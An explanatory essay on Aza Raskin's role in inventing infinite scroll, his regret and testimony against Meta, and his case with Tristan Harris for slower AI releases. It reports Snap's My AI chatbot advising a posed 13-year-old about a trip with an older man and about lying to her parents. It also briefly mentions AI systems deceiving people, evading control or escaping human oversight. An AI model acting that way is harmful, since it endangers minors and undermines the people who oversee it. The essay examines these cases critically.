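# Aza Raskin's regret over infinite scroll and the warning he draws from it for AI releases

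## How infinite scroll was made and what Raskin regrets

Aza Raskin (born 1984) is an American interface designer who helped create infinite scroll, which loads more content automatically as the user nears the bottom of a page. He worked on it in 2006 at Humanized, a small software company he co-founded. Almost all social media companies later adopted it, and Raskin became one of its best-known critics. In 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Randima Fernando. The nonprofit campaigns against the harms of social media and, more recently, of AI. Since their 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma", Raskin and Harris have used the history of social media to argue that companies should release new AI more slowly. Much of the argument's force comes from Raskin's own part in that history.

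Aza Raskin said in *Designing AI for people and the planet*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, that the word "humane" in the Center's name comes from his father, Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple. Jef Raskin believed that designers had to learn the mind's weak points, much as a chair maker has to learn how a back bends, or their products would end up hurting people. He died in 2005, and his son set up Humanized that year to carry on the work. One of the company's maxims was that the user's train of thought is sacred, so infinite scroll came out of a school of design that meant to protect attention.

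### How it works

Pagination, which predates infinite scroll, divides a site's content into numbered pages that the user clicks through. Each click once made the browser discard the current page and load a new one. Raskin's example is MapQuest, an early map site where users had to press a button and wait for everything to reload before they could see the next stretch of road. Ajax later let a script inside a page request data from the server in the background and add it to the page without reloading.

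Infinite scroll uses Ajax to load a list in batches. The server first sends a batch of, say, twenty posts. A script in the page tracks how far the user has scrolled and, when they get close to the bottom, requests the next batch and adds it to the end. This repeats as the user scrolls, so if each batch arrives in time, they never reach the bottom of the page.

Infinite scroll removes a small decision. At the end of a numbered page, a reader has to notice that the page has ended, decide whether to see more, and click. Raskin recalls thinking that whenever he made users choose something they didn't care about, he had failed as a designer. Someone who reaches the end of a list of search results without finding the right one plainly wants more, so the site doesn't need to ask. This reasoning holds for a reader who is looking for something and will stop on finding it. For a reader with no particular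 goal, the end of the page may be the only prompt to consider whether to go on. Psychologists and designers call this kind of break a stopping cue.

### The 2006 record

Raskin's colleague Atul Varma wrote Humanized's case for the technique in an essay against "more" pages. The essay's web address, which a reader posted in a comment under Pot's *A case against pagers*, contains the date 25 April 2006. Three months later, Matt (2006) brought the essay to a wider audience by quoting it at length in *No more "more" pages?*, a post on the blog of the software company 37signals.

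Varma complained that page numbers are meaningless because nobody can tell what page four holds, or find a good item there again without clicking around. His more serious complaint was that the click interrupts people's reading and makes them think about how to get more. A reader who has to stop, he wrote, has "the opportunity to leave the site", and often takes it. "Don't force the user to ask for more content," he advised. To avoid the interruption, Humanized gave its news reader a feature called Humanized History that added older posts whenever the user got near the bottom.

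Raskin wrote the passage on behalf of readers, who he thought should not be interrupted. But it treats every reader who leaves as a loss, so a site owner who sold advertising could have agreed with all of it. Microsoft's search site Live.com had a similar feature by then, and its developers recommended it in the same terms. Most people never clicked "next page", so the team removed the link, and users then looked at more results. Platforms count views as engagement, along with time spent, clicks and return visits.

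Plenty of designers disliked the idea, but without much alarm. Matt objected that Humanized History "turns your scrollbar into a liar". A scrollbar shows how long a page is and how far down the user has come. With infinite scroll, the apparent bottom turns out to be the middle, and the marker jumps each time a batch arrives. Most of the 64 comments under the post made similar complaints. People could not bookmark their place or get back to an item they had seen, page footers became awkward, and the feature failed in browsers without JavaScript. Several commenters thought it would suit a news reader better than a search engine.

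A few other commenters saw drawbacks for users. One, signing as Bob, thought the pause at the bottom of a search page could be good because it makes people think about what they are really searching for. Another described the anxiety of never knowing when the results would end. A third predicted that users would forget what they had come for and turn into "Internet zombies" who woke up much later on some other site.

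Raskin joined the discussion on its first day, 19 July 2006. He acknowledged the scrollbar problem and said his team had added large dates between posts as landmarks. He added that anyone using a keyboard or a scroll wheel would hardly notice the jumps, and that user testing was a better guide than pontification. He did not mention Bob's pause.

### Who was first

Raskin usually says that he invented infinite scroll, but Microsoft's engineers have the better-documented claim. In *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)*, Williams writes that he, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago invented it in 2005 for the image search of MSN Search, the service that became Bing. They had spent a lunch going through search records. Users stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of web queries but only 43% of image queries, and it took the first eight pages to account for 75% of image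 queries. One person had clicked through to page twenty-something before choosing a picture of a chocolate cake. Williams says that, with people clicking through so many pages, a continuous page was an obvious step, though in practice the page stopped at 1,000 images.

Microsoft filed for a patent on 14 February 2006 and launched the feature on 8 March, about seven weeks before the date on Varma's essay. PhobosLab's *"Load More" is not the Answer* (2010), a programmer's blog post, offers limited outside support. It credits MSN Search with the first infinite scroll its author could remember, but says there may have been earlier ones.

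Parts of the idea are older still. In *Death to Paging!* (Looks Good Works Well, 28 June 2005), a developer at the travel technology company Sabre presented Rico LiveGrid, a table that fetched rows from a database as the user dragged a scrollbar. One demonstration let users scroll through about a thousand films in a window ten rows high. The developer had written something similar for desktop software in 1998. LiveGrid loaded rows on scrolling before either Microsoft or Humanized had released their versions. It removed the need to click for more results, but its scrollbar represented the whole set, so the end was still visible. The developer listed as an advantage that users could see how many results there were and where they were in the set.

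The best evidence that Humanized did not copy Microsoft is a comment Raskin wrote in July 2006. He said that people pointed his team to Live.com after the team had come up with its own reader, and he called Microsoft's version a poor implementation of a sound concept. This is his own account, but he gave it publicly at the time, when nobody was disputing the credit and he had no reason to expect anyone to care. It is fair to describe Raskin, who worked with colleagues, as an independent early designer of infinite scroll and an energetic advocate for it, but nothing shows he was the first.

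Twenty years later, a lawyer for Meta told Raskin in court that someone else had published a blog post about the same invention a couple of months before him. By his own account in Center for Humane Technology's *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, Raskin answered that this was rather good news because it eased some of his guilt. *'Lifetimes Wasted' From Scrolling Tech, Meta's NM Jury Hears* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that he called himself "an inventor" of infinite scroll, which is roughly accurate.

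### What he regrets

By 2019 Raskin was expressing regret in public. An older version of Wikipedia's *Infinite scrolling* quotes him as saying that year that he "did not foresee the consequences". On 11 June 2019 he tweeted that making something easy to use "does not mean best for the user or humanity", a lesson reproduced in Opal's *Infinite scroll is a lot more than just a simple UX design decision*. The tweet criticizes his own method and applies well beyond scrolling, because designers of his generation thought their job was to make things easy to use. Coding Horror's *The End of Pagination*, a programmer's essay written after Twitter's timeline and Google's image search had adopted endless pages, still treats pagination as friction to remove.

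Raskin later told Masters of Scale that he also promoted the design, going around to Twitter, Google and others to explain that it was a better and more efficient interface. It is hard to tell whether those visits changed anything. Both companies adopted endless pages, but either could have picked up the idea from Microsoft's version, which had been public since March 2006. Raskin says he was thinking about friction for the individual user and did not see that companies had an incentive to capture attention and would carry the design to billions of people. He dislikes the phrase "unintended consequences" and prefers "unconsidered", which puts more of the blame on the designer.

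Raskin's story got its fullest public test on 26 February 2026, when he testified in Santa Fe in New Mexico's case against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023 under an unfair trade practices law, arguing that the company had failed to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. Raskin appeared as a fact witness, so he could describe his own experience but not give expert opinions on what social media does to people. He told the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that whenever he strayed towards incentives, Meta's lawyers objected and the court switched on a white noise machine so that the jury could not hear the argument at the bench. He estimated that this happened every three or four minutes. The state got one of the Center's 2018 funding documents into evidence over Meta's opposition, and reading it aloud let Raskin tell the jury things about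 teenagers and democracy that he could not say in his own words.

In an interview for NPR's *How will two landmark social media verdicts reshape how we use this technology?* (2026), given after juries in New Mexico and California had found against the companies, Raskin repeated what he had said about himself in his testimony. Infinite scroll removes a stopping cue. A drinker who reaches the bottom of a wine glass has a moment to decide whether to have another, but would drink much more if the glass kept refilling itself. Understanding this did not protect Raskin. He found himself slipping off to the bathroom during dinner to scroll, and eventually wrote software to slow his scrolling down. He described this to NPR as breaking an addiction, though Swift (2026), in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey to its power*, noted that he had mostly avoided that word on the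 stand.

Raskin is reporting only his own habits. Knowing the trick was not enough for him to resist it, but his account cannot show how common that experience is, or how much of the pull came from the missing page break rather than the content.

### The design and the business model

Raskin keeps those two things apart more carefully than headlines about a remorseful inventor suggest. He criticizes the design only for removing the moment in which a person would have chosen whether to keep scrolling, by using something designers know about the mind and users generally don't.

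Raskin attributes the rest to what he calls the engagement business model. In nearly every interview, he says that "incentives eat intentions". He told Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Hoffman's co-host Aria Finger that an inventor has a short time at the start to shape how people will use an invention before the incentives take over. The Center for Humane Technology republished that conversation as *FEED DROP*. If a social media company lets engagement fall, its share price and bonuses fall too, and competitors move in, so its staff will use whatever keeps people on the page, regardless of who designed it or why.

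Finger asked whether the problem was advertising, and whether Facebook would be any better if it charged $20 a month. Raskin thought it wouldn't necessarily be. Netflix sells subscriptions, and its former chief executive Reed Hastings still named sleep as its main competitor. Finger then gave an example from her own life that fits Raskin's view rather well. She had used Twitter for ten years without much difficulty, until she switched from the feed she had put together herself to the "For You" tab, where the company's algorithm picks the posts. After that she could hardly stop using it. Twitter's timeline had been endless for years before she switched, so infinite scroll is unlikely to explain the change.

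If Raskin is right about incentives, removing infinite scroll would not be enough, because a company with the same incentives would look for something equally effective. His remedies show that he partly accepts this, though two of them change only the design. He told NPR in April 2026 that platforms could make users click to see the next page and could stop videos from playing automatically, and that even this "would already do a lot". The click would roughly restore the stopping cue that existed before 2006.

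The remedy Raskin talks about most is a delay that would reduce a company's revenue. A court could order Meta to add 100 or 200 milliseconds to its page load times, then raise or lower the figure as the harms grew or shrank. He cites Amazon's finding that each extra 100 milliseconds cost it 1% of its revenue, and reasons that a social media company facing such a penalty would fix its product quickly. In the conversation with Hoffman, he imagined a new democratic body setting the delays, with experts ranking each platform by the damage it did, because he would not trust either political party with the power. He has also tried a delay on himself. Testifying again at the end of July 2026, in Tennessee's trial against Meta, he said the delay that broke infinite scroll's hold on him took "less than 10 lines of code", according to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury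 Told*.

Raskin says the delay would be too short to perceive, but also that it would work like a speed bump, giving people time to think. It is hard to see how people could use a pause to reconsider if they did not notice it. He also compares the delay to bad Wi-Fi on an aeroplane, where Instagram loads so slowly that the passenger gives up and does something else, but anybody would notice that wait. A very short delay might still reduce use, as the Amazon figure suggests (though that figure is for a shop), but it would do so by penalising the company, and users would have no more of a stopping cue than before.

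When his NPR interviewers suggested that this sounded like a nanny state making private companies worsen their products, Raskin answered that people had once said the same about seat belts.

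## The case Raskin and Harris make for slower AI releases

Raskin's warning about AI starts from what companies competing for attention did with infinite scroll. He told Masters of Scale that he has seen the same thing happen repeatedly, because technologists judge an invention by the "possible", meaning its best uses. He thinks they should look at the "probable", meaning the uses that competition will push it into. Social media achieved the possible by helping friends keep in touch and small businesses find customers. In Raskin's view, the probable happened too, as social media trained people to react and crave attention. He thinks anyone who had looked at the incentives could have predicted this.

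If he is right, the time to act is before the incentives take hold. He wants developers to work out how bad actors could misuse a product, which is called red-teaming. He also wants them to work out what ordinary companies, their own and others, will do with it under bad incentives, which he calls yellow-teaming.

A company that finds a problem this way can't do much about it alone. Raskin gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg in 2012. Even if Zuckerberg had foreseen that Facebook would have to go after younger and younger users, holding back would only have left them to a competitor, eventually TikTok. But he could have used his money and connections to push for rules that bound every platform. Raskin thinks the heads of AI companies have the same opportunity now.

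### "The AI Dilemma"

Harris and Raskin first set out the full argument on 9 March 2023, days before OpenAI released GPT-4, in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They did not mention infinite scroll. They began with three rules, the first of which is that a new technology creates new responsibilities, which the law then has to cover. For example, Americans did not need a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras went on sale, and the jurist Louis Brandeis had to develop one largely from scratch. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy unless the racers coordinate, because no single player can stop it.

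Social media is their main evidence. When someone scrolls through TikTok, an AI predicts which video will keep them scrolling. Harris and Raskin call society's meeting with this "curation AI" first contact, and say humanity lost. The AI was simple, and its engineers were only trying to maximise engagement, which seemed harmless. Yet Harris and Raskin blame it for addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. Their argument depends on some of the serious claims in that list being true, though not all of them.

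By the time people recognised the damage, social media was hard to remove. Teenagers without an Instagram or Snapchat account were socially excluded, journalists depended on Twitter, and election campaigns relied on social media feeds. The companies had also become too big a part of the economy to remove without a major shock. Harris and Raskin call this entanglement, and the case for slower releases depends on it more than on any particular harm. Releasing early and learning from mistakes would make sense if society could repair a technology after release, but if entanglement comes first, people may understand the mistakes and still be unable to correct them.

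Second contact is society's meeting with generative AI, or "creation AI". Unlike curation AI, which could only rearrange what people had posted, the new systems could write, copy a voice from three seconds of audio and find security holes in software. They were also spreading much faster. Harris and Raskin said Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft had just put its own AI chatbot in the Windows 11 taskbar. On this view, society might now have months rather than years to change course. User numbers are only a rough guide to entanglement, though, since someone who has tried a chatbot a few times can easily give it up.

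Harris and Raskin also argued that developers did not know what they were releasing. As models grew, they gained abilities that nobody had planned or could predict, such as answering questions in Persian after being trained to answer them only in English. Researchers had just found that OpenAI's models could work out what people were thinking almost as well as a nine-year-old, an ability that had been developing unnoticed for about two years. ChatGPT's knowledge of research chemistry became known after more than 100 million people had access to the chatbot. AI researchers told the pair that they had no way of finding out what other abilities the models had. A company in that position cannot honestly say that its product is safe, however good its intentions.

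### The My AI test

Their example of a rushed release was My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that Snap had recently added to Snapchat. It was pinned to the top of users' friends lists and answered at any hour. On the day of the talk, Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl and told it she had met someone 18 years older on Snapchat. He was taking her out of state on a surprise trip, and she would turn 13 while they were away. My AI said it sounded like fun. When she asked how to make her first time having sex special, it told her to wait until she was ready and to practise safe sex, then suggested candles or music. Harris tweeted the results the next day. In the tweet, which Dazed reproduced in *Snapchat virtual friend My AI is a Black Mirror episode*, he wrote that the chatbot had also explained how to lie to her parents about the trip.

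This was one conversation by a campaigner looking for a failure, but a journalist soon found another failure. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post posed as a 15-year-old planning a party, and My AI told him how to hide the smell of cannabis and alcohol (The Irish Times, *A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot*, 2023). Raskin blamed the race between AI companies more than Snap itself, telling the Post, "In the AI race, Snap is collateral damage" (article copied on the blog *todays tech thing*, 2023). He said Snap had to release a chatbot before its competitors did, and was now looking for people who knew how to make one safe while its own was already talking to children.

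Snap responded on 4 April in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* (2023), saying it had started slowly, with paying subscribers, and had learned about many kinds of misuse from people "trying to trick the chatbot". Snap found only 0.01% of My AI's replies "non-conforming", and its examples were replies that repeated inappropriate words. That figure doesn't really address Raskin's criticism, because the danger lay in what the girl had said earlier. A suggestion of candles or music contains no inappropriate words, so a check on language could easily miss it. Snap did address this more directly by adding OpenAI's moderation technology and having the chatbot take the user's age into account.

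On 19 April 2023, Snap opened My AI to everyone. Snap (2023) said that day that it was still preparing tools to let parents see whether their teenagers were using it. This was a staged release of a sort, since Snap gave the chatbot to a limited group, fixed some faults and then widened access. But the first stage lasted only about two months, and Snap alone decided when it was over. Common Sense Media's later review, *My AI*, found that testers using accounts set up to resemble minors' could still easily get similar advice about sex and hiding beer.

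US regulators took much longer. On 16 January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI's risks to young users to the Justice Department (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, 2025). The FTC does not usually announce referrals, and it did not publish the complaint. The three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral while the two Republicans were absent, according to MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges*. One of those Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, who was about to take over the agency, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the complaint misread the law and conflicted with the First Amendment. A Snap spokesperson said the complaint was "based on inaccuracies", according to *The FTC is referring a complaint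 over Snap's AI chatbot*.

Two states have since sued Snap over the same issue. Utah sued on 30 June 2025, alleging, among other things, that My AI lacked proper testing and told minors how to set the mood for sex with an adult, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). West Virginia sued on 5 November 2026. Its complaint, as described in Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), cites advice to a user who said she was 12 and planned to meet a man of 31. This matches Raskin's test, in which the girl had not yet turned 13.

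Both suits are mainly about other parts of Snapchat. West Virginia alleges that people inside Snap described features including its endless-scroll feeds as "accidentally addictive". The claims about My AI are still allegations more than three and a half years after Raskin took his screenshots, which is roughly the delay he and Harris would have predicted. But Snap changed the chatbot within weeks of the bad publicity, so a product can sometimes be fixed after release, even if these fixes were incomplete.

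### What they asked for

In the talk, Harris and Raskin said they had asked the leading AI safety people they knew what would help most. The answer was to selectively slow down the public deployment of large language models, while research and building AI could continue. Harris and Raskin wanted society to presume a system unsafe until its makers had shown otherwise, as it does with drugs and aeroplanes, so that the public would not have to prove it dangerous.

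They also relayed two proposals from others. The first would require developers to know who their customers were before giving them a new model. The second would make developers liable for the damage a model did, even if it had leaked, much as parents pay for what their child breaks in a supermarket. Since no company could realistically slow down alone, Harris and Raskin wanted the companies to negotiate an agreement. They suggested a televised discussion between the heads of the major labs, safety experts and civic figures to get the public involved.

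Raskin and Harris didn't say who would judge whether a model was safe, or how much evidence would be enough. That is a serious gap because a chatbot, unlike a medicine, has no single stated use for a regulator to test. If nobody can discover everything a model can do, as they claimed, no developer could fully meet the burden of proof. Taken literally, the presumption would keep every large model off the market, though the word "selectively" suggests they meant something milder.

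They expected people to object that America would lose to China, and replied that unregulated social media had already divided American society and that doing the same with AI would weaken the country further. They said China's government considered large language models unsafe and kept them from the public because it could not be sure of stopping them from discussing Tiananmen Square. Slower American releases would also slow China, they argued, since its developers followed American work and benefited from open models. Facebook had released a model to researchers 13 days earlier, and it had leaked online within days. They added that American research could continue at full speed and that export controls would help preserve the lead. Much of this argument depends on China remaining a follower, because a country that builds strong models of its own has less need of American releases.

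Later that month, Harris and Raskin made their case in a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom they had quoted in the talk as saying that AI is to the symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. The essay's title begins "You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill" and adds that the blue ones have run out. The three writers open by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%, a passage Lohre reproduces in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. In the talk, Harris and Raskin had compared these engineers to AI researchers, half of whom, they said, saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI.

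### How the argument has changed

In the talk, Harris and Raskin also predicted a race to intimacy, in which chatbot companies would compete for the closest relationship in a user's life, as social media companies had competed for attention. Raskin has since made this one of his main themes. He says an AI companion's chief competitor is other people, because users talking to a friend are not using the product.

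In the interview republished by the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin put this to Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, who objected that the company did not yet have a business model based on engagement. Raskin agreed that OpenAI was not earning money directly from engagement, but thought it still had an incentive to seek it. More users raise the company's valuation, which helps it buy talent and chips and train a better model, which attracts more users.

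Hoffman also suspected that chatbots had prevented more suicides than they had caused. Raskin replied that only the companies could find out, and that they had good reason not to look because the answer could make them liable. His organisation has provided expert witnesses in suicide lawsuits against OpenAI and the companion-chatbot maker Character.AI. The two agreed that transparency laws are needed. Raskin also wants protection for whistleblowers and strict limits on engagement-based business models for children's AI companions.

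Harris and Raskin have made a bigger change in what they want to slow down. In 2023 they insisted that they were not asking anyone to stop building AI. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris said that society needs to be able to refuse to build some kinds of superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In the talk, they had called the danger of self-improving AI escaping human control real but said it was not their subject. By 2026 it was central to their case. Raskin said in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that companies were automating coding in order to automate AI research, with each model helping to build a stronger one. Delaying public release would do little about this, because most of it would happen inside the companies.

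Hoffman thinks calls for a pause are self-defeating because only conscientious developers will listen, and they will lose the lead to people who care less about safety. Raskin would not give Finger a plain yes or no on a pause, and said the aim was to develop AI differently. But he accepts that a company can't slow down alone, which was the point of his Zuckerberg example, and he now puts most of his hope in international agreement. He thinks that if things go well, the United States and China will inevitably have agreed on red lines for AI at some point. He expects them to do it out of self-interest, once their leaders understand that they are racing towards something they may not be able to control. He thinks nobody has seriously tried to get an agreement, and suggests locking delegates from 100 countries in a hotel for six weeks until they reach one.

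Raskin's model is *The Day After*, a 1980s television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched, including President Reagan. He credits it with helping to make arms control possible, because everyone who saw it knew that everyone else had seen it too. He hopes that *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which he appears, can do something similar. Iceland's president offered to help after somebody sent the film to the ten most influential people they knew. Public awareness is still low. When Raskin asked a UN audience of 100 or 200 people who had heard of his examples of AI systems deceiving people or evading control, two or three raised their hands.

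Raskin's account of China has also changed. In 2023 he and Harris said that Beijing was holding language models back from the public. He now describes China as racing to deploy AI throughout its society, and the United States as racing to build the most powerful system. He still argues that China does not justify American haste, but no longer on the ground that Beijing is holding models back.

Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, came fairly close to what Raskin had asked for in 2023. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to 40 companies so they could start patching banks and other infrastructure. Raskin called this "a reasonable job", but complained that private companies controlled the decision and the access, while governments were left out. There was little about this drawback of a slow release in the 2023 talk. Giving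 everyone a dangerous model would let anyone attack a hospital with it, but limiting it to a few companies gives them power over everyone else. Raskin wants a middle path but says people still have to find it.

Raskin faces a smaller version of the problem at the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit he co-founded that uses AI to decode animal communication, where he has worked since 2017. Its NatureLM model learns from many species at once, and does better on animal sounds after training on human speech and music. Raskin told Hoffman that poachers and factory farms might use the technology to exploit animals. He said he keeps raising this with his colleagues, but within two meetings they are back to discussing only their own responsible use. He has not explained in these interviews who may use the models or what the project has to show before it releases one.

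## Whether endless feeds did the damage claimed

Social media supports Harris and Raskin's warning about AI only if it did harm. Their case against endless feeds combines three claims: that infinite scroll keeps people on a feed for longer, that people don't want to spend that extra time, and that feeds harm mental health and politics. Some of these could be true without the others. For instance, infinite scroll might add time that people enjoy, or a feed might make people miserable because of what it shows them, even if they look only briefly.

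### Raskin's lifetimes estimates

In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, Raskin estimates that infinite scroll wastes "something like half a million human lifetimes" every month, though he says he doesn't remember the exact figure. In *the man who ruined the internet*, a newsletter written after the 2026 Los Angeles verdict, Morris attributes to him a far higher estimate of 200,000 lifetimes a day, or about six million a month.

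The higher figure, 200,000 lifetimes a day, is impossible. An 80-year life lasts about 700,000 hours, so 200,000 lifetimes are 140 billion hours, or 28 hours a day for each of 5 billion users. DataReportal, which compiles internet statistics, counted about 5.66 billion social media accounts in October 2025, but dividing by that number still gives 25 hours a day. Even if a lifetime includes only waking hours, every user would have to scroll all the time they were awake.

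The figure goes back at least to Johann Hari's book *Stolen Focus* (2022), which explains how Raskin reached it. He assumed that infinite scroll makes people spend 50% more time on sites like Twitter, which he considered a conservative estimate, and multiplied that across billions of users. If he is right, infinite scroll accounts for a third of the time people now spend. DataReportal put typical use in early 2025 at 2 hours 21 minutes a day, and a third of that is 47 minutes. Across 5.66 billion accounts, this comes to about 6,300 lifetimes a day, or 190,000 a month. Someone may have mistakenly reported a monthly total as a daily one, though that is a guess.

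Half a million lifetimes a month works out at 2 to 2.3 hours a day for each user, depending on the user count. That is possible, but it is nearly all the time people spend on social media. Reaching that total means counting as waste the time people spent messaging friends or watching videos they were glad to have watched. Neither figure is evidence that infinite scroll adds time, because the 50% was an assumption.

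### Does it add time?

A platform could test whether infinite scroll does the damage claimed by giving some of its users page numbers for a few months. Published research relies mostly on smaller or less direct tests, with mixed results. Microsoft's Live.com team said in 2006 that users looked at more results once the "next page" link was gone. But when the craft marketplace Etsy tested infinite scroll on its search results, shoppers clicked on fewer items, according to a 2012 talk by its engineer Dan McKinley, *Design for Continuous Experimentation*. People shopping for something particular may not behave like people passing the time, so the Etsy result is weak evidence about Instagram.

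Academic researchers usually leave the endless feed in place and add something to interrupt it. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), Ruiz and colleagues had 30 people use either an ordinary endless feed or one that made them react to each post before seeing more. Those who had to react remembered the posts better, which suggests they were paying more attention, but most found the interface frustrating. In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues followed 72 people for a week and noted that users get used to interruptions that don't depend on what they are doing.

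One response is to make the interruption stronger over time. *Can't Stop* (2026), a week-long study of 104 people, compared a single pop-up, like the reminders TikTok and Instagram already use, with visual and haptic interference that builds to a peak after three and a half minutes. Such studies can show which reminder works best, but not how much time infinite scroll added, since an intrusive reminder might also stop people from reading a paginated site.

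Raskin's wine glass that keeps refilling itself closely resembles a well-known experiment. Brian Wansink and colleagues (2005), in *Bottomless Bowls*, gave 54 people soup, some of them in bowls that slowly refilled through a hidden tube. Those people ate 73% more but didn't think they had eaten more. The result would deserve little trust on Wansink's word alone. Cornell University found in 2018 that he had committed scientific misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. But Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 464 people, having registered their plan in advance, and again found that people ate more from the refilling bowls without realising it. The effect was about half as large, at 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.84. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another.)

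So people do use visible endings to decide when to stop, at least when eating soup. But the diners didn't know about the tube, whereas anyone who has used Instagram knows that the feed won't end. Infinite scroll probably adds time for people browsing without a goal, but none of this evidence supports a figure of 50%.

### Is the extra time unwanted?

The evidence is better on this point, though it concerns social media as a whole. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants who could set daily limits on their own apps cut their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This suggests a self-control problem, since people without one would have no use for such limits. Others were paid to cut down for three weeks and still used their phones less after the payments stopped,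 as one would expect if use is partly habit. The economists estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

If that share held worldwide, which is a big assumption, people would be spending about 180,000 lifetimes a month on social media against their better judgment. That is roughly a third of Raskin's monthly figure, and it includes overuse from every cause, including notifications, ranking and boredom.

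People may also use an app they would rather did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. On average they wanted $59, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. This is good evidence for what Harris and Raskin call entanglement, since many students stay mainly because the others do. Heavy use therefore does not prove that people are happy with the product.

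### Mental health

The best evidence on mental health comes from experiments that paid people to deactivate their accounts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to do so for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed up about an hour a day and raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. People who left for six weeks reported slightly better moods than those who left for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

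Those benefits are real but small. Sceptics can add that surveys of teenagers show only a weak link between technology use and well-being. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Even that link might exist partly because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

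Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who presided over New Mexico's case against Meta, accepted much larger estimates in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). They came from Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, who calculated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. He attributed 26% of cases of depressive symptoms to social media. Ward used a 2023 survey of the state's students, adjusted for other influences the survey recorded, along with published studies. His method, an attributable fraction, counts the extra cases among people exposed to something as cases it caused. This is valid only if nothing else explains the difference, and a survey taken at one moment can't easily rule out that depression leads teenagers to scroll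 more.

Ward's estimate is hard to reconcile with the deactivation results. If 40% of teenagers have symptoms of depression, and symptoms follow a bell curve, the whole group's symptoms would have to fall by almost 0.3 standard deviations to remove 26% of those cases. That is about five times the benefit of leaving Facebook. The two are not strictly comparable, because the experiments involved adults who left one platform for a few weeks while their friends stayed on it. Growing up when no one uses social media could have much larger effects, but no experiment has tested that, so Ward's numbers depend heavily on his assumptions.

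Meta's experts told the judge that studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health harm. He thought they demanded too much certainty and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including what a psychiatrist saw in her clinic and teachers saw in class. That approach is reasonable for deciding whether to act, but it gives a poor estimate of how large an effect is.

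The strongest answer to the sceptics is that averages can hide serious harm to a few users. An average effect of 0.06 could mean that a tenth of users suffered ten times as much and the rest were fine. In the 2020 experiment, the benefit of deactivating Instagram came mainly from women under 25. Meta's own figures, which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court cites, also suggest that problems are concentrated. An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with problematic use in a given week, and that 7.4% used it when most people would be asleep. In New, Mexico, the top 1% of teenagers by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day. But teenagers who are already in trouble may be more likely to become heavy users, so researchers can use these figures to decide where to look for harm, but not to work out how much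 of it the feed caused.

### Politics

Whether feeds have damaged democracy is even less clear. Leaving Facebook in 2018 made people's views on political issues somewhat less polarized, by 0.16 standard deviations, but they also knew less about the news. The larger 2020 experiment found almost no effect on polarization.

Other researchers have changed the feed without removing it. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. The new feed was just as endless, so the drop in time must be due to the ranking. This fits the experience of Finger, who could hardly stop using Twitter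 after switching to "For You".

Two later experiments on X found political effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. The reranking changed how warmly participants felt towards the opposing party by about two points out of 100. That is a small change, but Americans' feelings had previously taken about three years to shift that much.

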